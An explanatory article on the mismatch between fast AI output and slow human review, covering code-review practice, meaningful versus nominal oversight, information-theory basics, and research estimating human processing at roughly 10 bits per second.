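# Human information-processing limits and the review of high-volume AI output

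## What is the throughput problem in reviewing AI output?

AI systems now produce text, computer code and decisions quickly and cheaply, but the speed at which people can check them has not kept pace. This mismatch is the throughput problem, and software engineers encountered it early. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, describes running seven sessions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in parallel. Each session writes a change to his company's software, along with tests. Together they could in theory produce an enormous amount of work, but the day's output is limited to what Danjou can read and merge before constantly switching between tasks wears him out.

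Danjou runs Mergify, which sells tools for merging code, so he has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, but he does give his own numbers. He merged 120 changes in 2023 and around 330 in each of the next two years, and he was on course for about 650 in 2026, with nearly all of the increase coming from AI assistance. He also holds that a reviewer can handle only as many changes as before, which is in slight tension with those numbers. If every change still got a human review and reviewers were no faster, then either they had spare time to review the extra changes or they reviewed each change less thoroughly. His account includes some of both. He says reviewers once kept up easily because there was little to review, and he finds that his own judgement gets worse when he runs many sessions at once.

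Writing a software change usually used to take longer than reviewing it. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) points out that this was easy to miss because finished changes often sat in a queue until a colleague reviewed them. Slow writing limited how much reviewers had to check, though nobody had planned it that way, and AI removed that limit. Ronacher doubts that faster tools will solve the problem, because as long as a person has to answer for what the software does, that person has to understand what the machine made.

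The throughput problem also arises outside software, wherever some people are responsible for material that others can generate with little effort. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals all face it.

### Tokens, agents and pull requests

Most of these systems use a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text and produces new text one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. In ordinary English it averages about three-quarters of a word, so a 1,500-word document is roughly 2,000 tokens. Developers measure a model's output in tokens and usually pay for it by the token. The token count measures how much text a reviewer has to read, but not how difficult it is to check.

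An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with tools and little step-by-step direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines agents built on language models by a loop: the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. ("Plans" here means only that the model produces the sort of output that people would associate with planning if a human had written it.) Ordinary software around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back in. A coding agent might edit a file, run the tests, receive the error message, edit the file again, and stop when the tests pass. A chatbot that answers one question without such a loop is not an agent by this definition. The harness can also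 pause at set points for a person's approval, which is one of the places where review happens.

Coding agents usually submit their work for review as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into a software project. The author, human or machine, makes the change on a branch, a separate line of the project's code. Colleagues see the differences between the branch and the main code, known as a diff, and discuss them before the merge, as Thoughtworks' *Beyond vibe coding* explains. Engineers at Meta call the whole proposal a "diff".

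### What a reviewer does

Review means that a person examines an output, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to reject or change it. The reviewer reads the output, compares it with a standard, decides whether it passes, and responds.

Comparing generated text with a standard takes more work than it seems, because the reader first has to work out which standard applies. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on how institutions might cope with AI-generated submissions, Naito (2026) contrasts this with reading a thermometer, where the reader already knows that the number is a temperature and what to compare it with. Someone reading generated text has to identify what kind of statement each passage is. A factual report ought to be true, an inference plausible, a calculation correct and an opinion justified. Naito calls this sorting triage, though not in the medical sense. He distinguishes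 it from judgement, which is the evaluation itself, and from response, such as drafting a reasoned rejection, revising a treatment plan or writing a software patch.

The split matters because better models do not reduce the work in all three parts equally. Reviewers put less effort into judgement when errors become rare, but Naito thinks this is largely because they check less. Response still takes as much work, since a more accurate model produces more accepted outputs for somebody to act on. Triage does too, since a general-purpose model can produce any kind of statement. Naito argues this from theory and has not measured the three parts.

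Organisations also review for reasons other than catching errors. Will Larson's *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026) gives four reasons that apply at Imprint, a credit-card technology company: review lets experienced engineers teach others, it prevents mistakes, it prevents malicious changes, and the company's own compliance documents require an independent human to look at changes to some of its code. Larson believes that other methods now serve each purpose better, and in his experience even careful reviewers generally miss sabotage by someone competent. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) lists two purposes for the team behind Anthropic's coding agent: finding problems before release and keeping colleagues familiar with the code. A ten-second approval may satisfy a compliance rule without catching errors or teaching anyone anything.

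### Meaningful and nominal review

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to catch and stop an error. Nominal review is approval that an organisation records as review although nobody examined the output in the depth required.

Any one of the four conditions can fail while the others hold. Time is the obvious example. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of an automated reviewer, relays customers' reports that reviewers skim many pull requests rather than reading them closely. Anthropic has reason to repeat such reports because it sells a remedy, but Danjou makes much the same complaint about his own judgement.

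Reviewers can lack information even when they have plenty of time. Engineers at the security company Abnormal AI observe in *Make Every PR Prove Itself* that a diff shows what an agent typed but not whether the change works. They now have their agents attach evidence, such as a screenshot of the running software. One early screenshot showed a blank page, but the system filed it as proof anyway. The server had reported success and the page had the right title. A reviewer would have caught the fault by looking at the screenshot, but not by only confirming that there was one.

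A team has fewer competent reviewers than its headcount suggests. Danjou writes that on most teams, colleagues trust only one or two senior engineers to review certain parts of the code. Approval can also require authority. Larson's *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026) describes how an agent at Imprint can propose a change to the company's configuration settings, but only a person with a particular role can approve it.

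The two kinds of review look alike in the records because both leave an approval. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of pull requests written by AI agents, cautions that maintainers may inspect a change without commenting, so an empty record does not prove that nobody looked. People can also work on a change without independently judging its code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which people involved with AI-written pull requests were often steering the agent. Someone who has spent an hour telling an agent what to fix may know the code well, but has also helped produce it.

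Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, has described an intermediate arrangement in which a team of Claude instances reviews the pull requests and a human still approves them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*). Whether that approval is meaningful depends on what the person examines first, which is not clear from his description.

The distinction also matters legally. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. Naito notes that such a rule presupposes that reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much output arrives.

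### Bits, entropy and the information in a verdict

Researchers usually express the human limit in bits per second. A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Learning which of four equally likely possibilities is true gives two bits, and learning which of eight gives three. In general, learning that an outcome of probability p has occurred gives log₂(1/p) bits, so a less likely outcome gives more information.

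Entropy is the average of these values: the average number of bits needed to settle an uncertain outcome. The mathematician Claude Shannon gave the formula in 1948:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum covers all possible outcomes. For a fair coin, each side has probability one half and contributes half a bit, so H is 1 bit.

If an item has a 10% chance of being faulty and the reviewer always gets the verdict right, the verdict "faulty" carries log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits. The verdict "sound" carries only about 0.15 bits because it was expected. The average, weighted by how often each verdict occurs, is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits. If only one item in a hundred is faulty, the average drops to about 0.08 bits. If the reviewer approves everything regardless of its content, which is the extreme case of nominal review, the verdict carries no information because anyone could have predicted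 it.

Entropy measures uncertainty and doesn't account for the stakes. A verdict that carries 0.08 bits on average may still keep a dangerous drug dose out of a prescription.

The word "bit" can cause confusion because it also means a binary digit in a computer file. A signal's raw data rate is the number of these digits it delivers per second, useful or not. A video of a coin toss can deliver millions of them per second, but a viewer who only wants to know whether the coin came up heads gets one bit of information from it. Similarly, a pull request with 500 lines of code at 40 characters a line, stored at the usual eight binary digits per character, contains 160,000 binary digits, but the answer to whether the code is faulty gives at most one bit of information.

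A reviewer's yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, but reaching it can take a lot of work. Whether a particular 200-digit number is prime is also a yes-or-no question, and nobody could answer it with pencil and paper in an afternoon.

### Processing, judging and allotting

Discussions of AI and human limits often run together three questions that have different kinds of answers.

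Psychologists and neuroscientists run experiments to measure how fast people process information, and one much-discussed estimate is about 10 bits per second.

How fast a person can judge a piece of work depends on the work, what the person already knows, and the evidence available. Abnormal AI's screenshots, for example, speed up judgement without changing anything about the reviewer. Before, a reviewer who wanted to know whether a change worked often had to copy the code to a local machine and run it. With the screenshots attached, the reviewer compares them with what the change is supposed to do. So a figure in bits per second is not enough to work out how many pull requests a person can review per day.

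Deciding who reviews which outputs, and for how long, is a management question. Danjou would let routine updates to outside software libraries merge automatically once they pass their checks, and keep close reading for changes that alter how the product behaves or are hard to undo. Osmani, Lunt and Wang want to know what could go wrong with a change and which check, human or automated, should catch it. They call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for this. Their team uses a classifier to determine whether a change needs approval from nobody, one person or two.

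Review work can also be badly divided even when no one's reading speed changes. In an example on the blog apenwarr.ca, a programmer with a freshly generated fix can spend 27 minutes going through it or send it unread to a colleague, who will still take five hours over it. Sending it unread saves the programmer time but annoys the colleague.

A backlog of unreviewed work can therefore have different causes. The changes may be hard to understand, they may arrive without evidence that they work, or, as in Ronacher's old queues, they may be waiting for somebody to open them. Faster reading would make little difference to that last kind of backlog, but better scheduling would clear it. Scheduling would do little, however, for a change that takes a competent engineer a whole day to understand.

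## How fast can a person consciously process information?

The best-known estimate is about 10 bits per second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) calculated it from speeds that others had recorded for typists, gamers, memory champions and laboratory volunteers. According to The New York Times (2024), Meister had wanted to give an introductory class some basic numbers about the brain and found that nobody had established this one.

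### Counting choices in bits

The quantity being estimated is behavioural throughput, the rate at which a person turns information into choices that matter for a task. In principle, an observer could list everything a person might do in the next second, estimate how likely each action is, and calculate the entropy, but the result would depend on how finely the observer described the actions. Treating a 91-millisecond keystroke as different from a 92-millisecond one raises the entropy, and more precise timing would raise it further.

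A task removes this problem because it settles which differences count. Someone copying a manuscript has to hit the right keys. How hard they hit them, and whether they blink in between, makes no difference to the page, so Zheng and Meister treat such variation as noise and subtract it:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions. H(A|C) is the entropy that remains for an observer who knows the context C, which is the task and everything the person has done so far. An observer with the manuscript can predict every keystroke of a perfect typist, so H(A|C) is zero and all of H(A) counts as information. A careless typist's slips are unpredictable even with the manuscript, so they reduce I.

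The result applies to a person doing a particular task. A typist copying a page that repeats a single letter conveys almost no information, however fast they type. To find the limit, Zheng and Meister therefore looked mostly at people working as fast as they could on material that was hard to predict.

### Typing, speedcubing and memorising cards

An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, and the typist would be working at nearly 48 bits per second. But English is very predictable. After "the United Stat", the next letter tells the reader almost nothing. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries only about 1 bit per character once the reader can use what came before. So:

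2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The discount is fair because typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters. But 120 words a minute is unusually fast. The New York Times reports an average of 51 words a minute for 168,000 volunteers, or about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

Finger movement may be what limits these rates, but speech is not much faster: 160 words a minute, the recommended pace for narrating an instructional presentation, is about 13 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found a better test in blindfolded speedcubing, which separates taking information in from acting on it. The competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. When Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, he spent about 5.5 of them on inspection. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹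 possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits. (The paper prints 10¹⁶, evidently a slip, but its 65 bits are right.) Taking in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds is a rate of 11.8 bits per second.

Cubers also tend to split their time about evenly between inspecting and solving, which would be odd if hand speed were what limited them. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister uses such comparisons to argue that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

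The cuber may be limited by having to remember the arrangement for about ten seconds. Zheng and Meister next looked at competitive memorisers, who have to retain information for much longer. In Speed Cards, competitors study a shuffled deck and start recalling its order five minutes after first seeing it. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, so memorising one takes in about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied the deck for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. In 5 Minute Binary, competitors study pages of ones and zeros for five minutes. The record is 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits per second.

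These calculations count only the time spent studying. Including the time Cherry spent turning the cube lowers his rate to about 5 bits per second. The rates also come from world records, set by people who have trained themselves in special techniques, such as imagining the cards along a familiar walk, so most people would be much slower.

### How far the estimates spread

Zheng and Meister's table covers twelve activities:

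| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal | about 5 |
| Tetris, top-ranked players | about 7 |
| StarCraft, professional players | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Aimed movements in the laboratory | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
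| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |

The highest figure in the table is about ten times the lowest, partly because the researchers counted information differently. For example, the table gives 13 bits per second for listening and 39 for speaking, even though the listener hears the same words the speaker says. The listening figure uses Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character. The speaking figure comes from a study that counted much of the redundancy in language as information, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge.

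Zheng and Meister calculate the reading rate from eye movements, again counting each character as one bit. A reader's eye stays on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters, which gives 28 to 45 characters per second. The calculation doesn't account for how much the reader understands or remembers.

An estimate for object recognition comes from a 1956 experiment in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings at once for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one object, most recognised two, and one person recognised three. If each answer is a choice from about a thousand common nouns, it carries about 10 bits, so two answers in half a second come to 40 bits per second. This rate applies to a very short burst and leaves out the time people took to say what they had seen. Nobody tested whether they could keep it up for a minute.

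The paper's estimates for gaming are even rougher. Top StarCraft players make up to 1,000 actions a minute during intense battles. At 1 bit per action, that is 16.7 bits per second, which matches the paper's appendix, but its table lists 10. For Tetris, the paper assumes up to 36 possible placements per piece and three to four pieces a second. Since log₂ 36 is about 5.2, this should give 16 to 21 bits per second, but the paper reports 7.

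Zheng and Meister call their numbers rough estimates, probably reliable to within a factor of two either way. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the range as about 5 to 20 bits per second, which excludes the three highest rows of the table. The figure of 10 bits per second is best taken as an order of magnitude. People seem to process between a few bits and a few tens of bits per second, depending on the task and how the information is counted, and nobody has shown a person making deliberate choices at hundreds of bits per second.

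### A billion bits in, ten bits out

Zheng and Meister contrast this rate with that of the senses. They estimate that a cone, a light-sensitive cell used in daytime vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about 6 million cones, which together could transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Rounding this to 10⁹ and dividing by 10 bits per second gives 10⁸, which Zheng and Meister call the sifting number. It means that about a hundred million bits arrive at the senses for every bit that affects what a person does.

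The size of the ratio depends on where one measures. The retina compresses the signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye, and Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) collects older and lower estimates. One study scaled up recordings from guinea pig retinas to estimate about 10 million bits per second for a human eye. A textbook chapter by the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann gives 10 million for vision, 1 million for touch and much less for the other senses, against at most about 40 for conscious processing. These figures put the ratio closer to 300,000 than to 100 million.

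The billion bits per second is also a capacity, the most that the cones could transmit under ideal conditions, whereas the 10 bits per second is the rate measured in people. An ordinary scene carries far less information than the cones could transmit, since neighbouring cones mostly receive similar light. The sifting number, which is the ratio of the two rates, therefore probably overstates how much information people discard. But even the lowest estimates leave an enormous gap, so showing someone more material does not mean that they can act on more of it.

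People tend to feel that they take in far more than this. Zheng and Meister attribute the feeling to the eyes' ability to turn to any detail on demand. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, which anyone can check by fixing on one letter of a page and counting how many neighbouring letters are still legible. But people see detail wherever they look, so the whole scene seems detailed.

The arithmetic doesn't support claims of photographic memory either. One artist is famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, that would be 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second.

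### Hick, Hyman and the time it takes to choose

Psychologists were measuring human performance in bits within a few years of Shannon's 1948 paper. In 1952 William Hick showed people up to ten lamps that lit up in random order and had them press the key that matched each lamp. Reaction time rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of lamps, so going from two lamps to four added about as much time as going from four to eight.

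Hick also used data that Julius Merkel collected in 1885. *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts that Merkel asked people to rest their fingers on ten keys and lift the finger that matched a numeral, with Arabic numerals for the right hand and Roman numerals for the left. Hick's formula used log(M + 1) for M stimuli because he counted "no signal yet" as another possibility.

Ray Hyman extended the result in 1953 by changing how likely each signal was while keeping the number of signals the same. People responded faster to signals they expected and more slowly to rare ones. So it was information, and not just the number of options, that predicted the delay. The usual form of the Hick–Hyman law is:

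RT = a + b·H

RT is the average reaction time and H is the entropy of the signal in bits. The constant a is the time needed to sense the signal and move the finger, which doesn't depend on the number of options. The constant b is the extra time for each bit. If b is 0.2 seconds, a choice among eight equally likely signals (3 bits) takes 0.4 seconds longer than a choice between two (1 bit). The person is then gaining information at 1/b, or 5 bits per second. That is about the rate in Zheng and Meister's table, and other choice experiments have found rates from a few bits per second to ten. Designers of computer interfaces have long used the same kind of calculation. *Interactive Inference* (2025) describes how they predict a user's response time by multiplying the information in a task by a measured constant.

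The psychologist Donald Laming disputed that a straight line relating time to bits shows that people have a fixed channel capacity, as a telephone line does. Shannon's capacity theorems concern long sequences of messages, which the sender can encode efficiently as a block, but someone watching lamps gets one signal at a time and can't do this. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* (Christie, Johnson and Schrater, 2023) describes a simulation in which each message raises the firing rate of one noisy model neuron, and a decoder counts the spikes until its uncertainty drops below a threshold. Decoding time rises with the logarithm of the number of possible messages, even without efficient encoding. The relationship between time and bits could therefore be more than a coincidence even if Laming is right.

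Findings also differ on how practice changes the effect of the number of options. Hick's participants had done at least 8,000 practice trials in his first experiment, and Christie and colleagues note that the logarithmic pattern appears in his data only after practice. Yet *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which the law held only for beginners, and well-trained people responded equally fast however many options there were. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* also reports that the effect seems to vanish when the link between signal and response is very simple or over-learned. The kind of task probably matters. But if extra options add no time for a trained person, that person is responding from habit and hardly choosing. In that case b is close to zero, and 1/b no longer describes a limit.

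### Fitts and Miller

In 1954, Paul Fitts measured the rate at which people process information when they move. He had people move an arm back and forth between two targets as fast as they could, and scored the difficulty of each movement in bits as log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A target 1 centimetre wide at a distance of 8 centimetres scores log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Halving the width or doubling the distance adds one bit. Fitts then divided the difficulty by the time taken to get a rate in bits per second. Across four tasks, practised people reached 10 to 12 bits per second at their best, in bursts of about 20 seconds.

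Hick and Fitts both concluded that the rate stayed roughly constant regardless of difficulty. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that it varied with difficulty in a continuous task. Eleven people used a joystick to follow a moving target whose path was more predictable in some conditions than in others. Because people can anticipate a predictable path, Lam and Zénon separated prediction from real-time error correction and measured how much information the corrections carried. This ranged from 1 to 12 bits per second and rose as the path became harder to predict. They suggest that people put in effort only where it improves the result. The top of the range is close to Fitts's figure, so the data are consistent with a ceiling of around 10 bits per second that people often stay well below.

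George Miller's "magical number seven, plus or minus two", from 1956, is a limit on how many items a person can hold in immediate memory at once, rather than on processing speed. Miller counted these items in chunks rather than bits, where a chunk is whatever the person treats as a single unit. Someone who reads binary digits in threes, so that 101 becomes "five" and 110 becomes "six", can hold 21 binary digits in seven chunks. Chess masters similarly chunk familiar groups of pieces, which lets them recall positions that novices can't. More recent estimates put the number of chunks nearer four. Experts and beginners can hold about the same number of chunks, but expertise makes the chunks larger, so an expert can hold far more of a familiar problem in mind.

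### Cognitive control at 3 to 4 bits per second

Zheng and Meister's figure is often cited alongside a lower one from *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016). The study set out to measure cognitive control, the set of processes by which people select what matters and settle conflicts between signals. Thirty adults aged 18 to 38 saw one, three or five arrows, each pointing left or right, and pressed a button to report which way the majority pointed. The arrows stayed on the screen for 0.25 to 2 seconds before a pattern of diamonds replaced them. Each person did 864 trials over two sessions.

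When all the arrows agreed, people were right at least 95% of the time, even at the shortest exposure. When three pointed one way and two the other, people were right 56% of the time after a quarter-second exposure, little better than guessing, and 75% of the time after two seconds.

To convert accuracy into capacity, Wu and colleagues assumed that a person shown five arrows looks at three at random, answers if all three point the same way, and otherwise tries another random three. When the arrows split 3:2, only one of the ten possible groups of three matches, so finding it takes ten tries on average. That means looking at 30 arrows, which corresponds to log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. If the arrows vanish before the person finds a matching group, the person guesses. Wu and colleagues then estimated each person's capacity as the value that best predicted their accuracy across all conditions. The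 average was 3.45 bits per second, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.12 to 3.70, and individuals ranged from 1.00 to 4.55. Estimates from the two sessions agreed well, although people improved slightly in the second.

Wu and colleagues' bits are not the same as Zheng and Meister's. Wu and colleagues define capacity as the logarithm of the number of arrows a person can scan per second, so 3.45 corresponds to about 11 arrows. Someone who scanned twice as fast would score 4.45, whereas an ordinary information rate would double. The two results therefore don't show that control runs at a third of the speed of typing.

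Applying Zheng and Meister's formula to the same experiment gives a third number. Left and right are equally likely, so H(A) is 1 bit. For someone who is right 75% of the time, H(A|C) is about 0.8 bits, which leaves about 0.2 bits per answer. People took about a second and a half to respond in that condition, so their throughput was under 0.15 bits per second, even though they were scanning 11 arrows a second according to the model. A hard judgement can fully occupy a person and still produce very little information, just as testing whether a large number is prime can take a lot of computation and produce only a yes or no.

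Wu and colleagues expect other kinds of thinking to fall in the same range, but they tested only one visual task. They also assumed a strategy that did not fit all their results. Under that strategy, people should do better with a 2:1 split than with a 4:1 split, but they did slightly worse, possibly because a single odd arrow among five stands out.

### One thing at a time

The deliberate stage of thinking is also serial. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and a moment later sees a letter, and has to respond to each with a different key. If the letter appears soon after the tone, the person responds to it late. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The usual explanation is that people can hear the tone and see the letter at the same time, but can choose only one response at a time, so they can't choose the response to the letter until they have chosen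 the one to the tone. If choosing the response to the tone takes 0.3 seconds and the letter appears 0.1 seconds after the tone, the second choice is delayed by about 0.2 seconds.

*Artificial Stupidity* lists three bottlenecks: the refractory period, short-term visual memory, and the attentional blink, in which people miss an item because it appears too soon after another they were looking for.

The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. At a party, a person can pick one conversation out of the noise but can't follow all of them, even though their ears receive every voice. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. Zheng and Meister point out that a player who could explore them all at once would have an obvious advantage, so it's unlikely that players just haven't thought of trying.

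People who feel they are doing several things at once are often switching rapidly between them. A driver looks from the road to the mirror to the dashboard, and each glance calls for a different judgement. Meister suggested to The Transmitter that the billion or so neurons of the prefrontal cortex might serve to manage this constant switching, though he presents this as a guess to be tested.

Nobody knows why the deliberate stage is serial. A common textbook explanation is that tasks compete for limited neural resources, but Zheng and Meister object that no one has identified the resource. A realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only about 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. One evolutionary idea is that early nervous systems existed to steer an animal towards food, and because an animal can take only one path at a time, human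 thought may have inherited the same restriction. That would explain how the limit arose, but not why it persists in a brain with so many spare neurons.

### Objections to the estimate

Xie and Alanwar report an objection by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who published a comment on the estimate. The two neuroscientists argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate cognition but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. For example, someone who trips and recovers makes many quick, precise muscle corrections without deciding on any of them. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting such signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

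Part of this dispute is about what to count. Zheng and Meister's method counts only what makes a difference to the task, so it ignores the work a typist does to stay upright in the chair. But balance is essential to a task like crossing a rocky stream. The claim that human behaviour runs at 10 bits per second is therefore too broad, and Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right to narrow it.

Even in deliberate tasks, it is also unclear which signal to count. Almost every figure in the table depends on an assumed range of possibilities, such as a thousand nouns for the drawings or one bit for each letter. Changing that range can change a result severalfold, as the two figures for spoken language show. A reader who has stopped following the text may still be moving through 40 characters a second, and a character count doesn't capture the work of spotting a contradiction between pages 3 and 90.

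In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026), who works on brain–computer interfaces at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, accepts the estimate of 10 bits per second but interprets it more narrowly, as the rate at which a person updates a high-level state of the task. A skilled Rubik's Cube solver decides which face to turn or which learned sequence to run, perhaps a few times a second. Each decision triggers a lot of activity in the fingers, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism, but this activity doesn't count toward the rate because it serves a choice already made. Similarly, a short remark between colleagues can convey a lot because it only has to refer to background they both already know.

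Jiang's article contains no new measurements, but its argument helps explain the findings on practice. Training may do little to increase how fast people make deliberate choices while greatly increasing how much each choice achieves. An expert and a novice could both work at 10 bits per second and get very different results.

These objections change what the number covers, but not the conclusion that the deliberate stage is slow and serial. Sauerbrei agrees that it is slow, Jiang's account is based on its slowness, and counting the signals differently still gives a result in the tens of bits per second. The claim that the rate is fixed is weaker, because people work below the ceiling when a task doesn't demand more, and habits can bypass it.

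People may also think faster than they can express their thoughts. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to build a high-bandwidth link between brain and computer because communicating through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second and that a telephone would work just as well. Jiang points out that all existing estimates come from people acting through their natural bodies, so they can't rule out that people form plans faster than they can act on them. The implants that Zheng and Meister discuss don't settle the question. One from 2021 decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one from 2023 decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second, both slower than a good typist.

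## What does that limit mean for reading and judging AI output?

One argument that human review of AI output is impossible rests on comparing the 10 bits per second directly with the speed of a language model. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second. By the count that gave the typist 10 bits per second (five characters a word, one bit a character), that is 375 bits per second. By this reasoning, one person, who processes 10 bits per second, can't keep up with even one model.

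But a reviewer only has to decide whether the text passes, not reproduce it. If an item has a 10% chance of being faulty, the verdict carries 0.47 bits on average, which would take about a twentieth of a second at 10 bits per second. Real reviews take far longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, timed experts as they graded reports, spreadsheets and other deliverables. A first grading took 109 minutes on average, enough time for a person to process about 65,000 bits at 10 bits per second.

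So the same limit makes review look either hopeless or instant, depending on which bits are counted. Both calculations leave out the work of reaching a verdict. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on research done with AI, lists some of that work: reading the original sources, examining assumptions, reproducing a result, consulting another expert or running an experiment. It also warns against inferring review time from the length of the output, since the novelty of the material and the consequences of a mistake matter too.

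A simple model shows how these things enter. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains a fault, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. A reviewer who wants to minimise total cost should then check for

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here q is the share of drafts that are faulty, c is the minutes lost later to a missed fault, and R is the minutes needed to repair a fault the reviewer finds. If q is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 and R is 10, so q† is about 0.85%. For drafts with a 10% fault rate, the reviewer should check for about 12 minutes. If a missed fault loses ten times as many minutes, the checking time rises to 24 minutes. If faults also take ten times as long to find, it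 rises to about two hours. The verdict carries 0.47 bits in all three cases.

The exact figures depend on the assumed search curve and on each draft having at most one fault that matters. Lijo's experiment used AI reviewers, so it doesn't confirm that people behave this way. But unlike the bit count, the model separates how uncertain the answer is from how hard it is to find.

### Reading speed

Researchers have measured reading better than any other part of the work. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined data from 18,573 participants in 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. If each character carries one bit, 238 words a minute is about 20 bits per second, roughly twice what a strict limit of 10 bits per second would allow.

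A model writing 100 tokens a second produces about 4,500 words a minute. At 238 words a minute each, it would take about 19 people, reading without a break, just to read the output.

Many leading models write more slowly than that. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists 69 tokens a second for the fastest setting of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5, which also has a fast mode that runs at roughly 2.5 times the standard speed. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 for DeepSeek's main model. These figures date from August and September 2026.

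| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 2,400 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | 3,100 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 3,500 | 15 |
| Round example | 100 | 4,500 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 5,900 | 25 |

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, customers can pay twice the price per token to run that newer model up to 2.5 times faster.

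Output speed is a poor measure of review load because somebody rarely needs to read everything, as the table assumes they do. Danjou's seven parallel sessions would need about 90 readers if every session wrote nonstop at 69 tokens a second. Yet he was on course to merge about 650 changes in 2026, or fewer than three per working day. Agents wait for tests to run and throw away failed attempts. They also produce long stretches of reasoning, which usually disappear once the code is finished (Osmani, 2026, *Agentic Code Review*).

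Faster reading wouldn't close the gap either. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016), in *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, reviewed the research on speed reading and found a trade-off between speed and comprehension. Readers are unlikely to get from around 250 words a minute to 500 or 750 and still understand the text as well. Skimming can be two to four times faster than reading, but Rayner and colleagues note that comprehension falls. (Public research grants, an endowment and a gift from Microsoft supported members of the team, as the Association for Psychological Science records.)

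Looking for mistakes can be slower than ordinary reading. Brysbaert describes old tests in which students read short paragraphs and marked a word near the end that didn't fit. Students read easy paragraphs at about 309 words a minute. They read college-level paragraphs at 212 words a minute on one test. On another, students tested in 1928 read 154 words a minute and those tested in 1978 read 130. At 130 words a minute, the work of 19 readers would take 35. The tests differed in length as well as difficulty, so harder text may not explain the whole drop.

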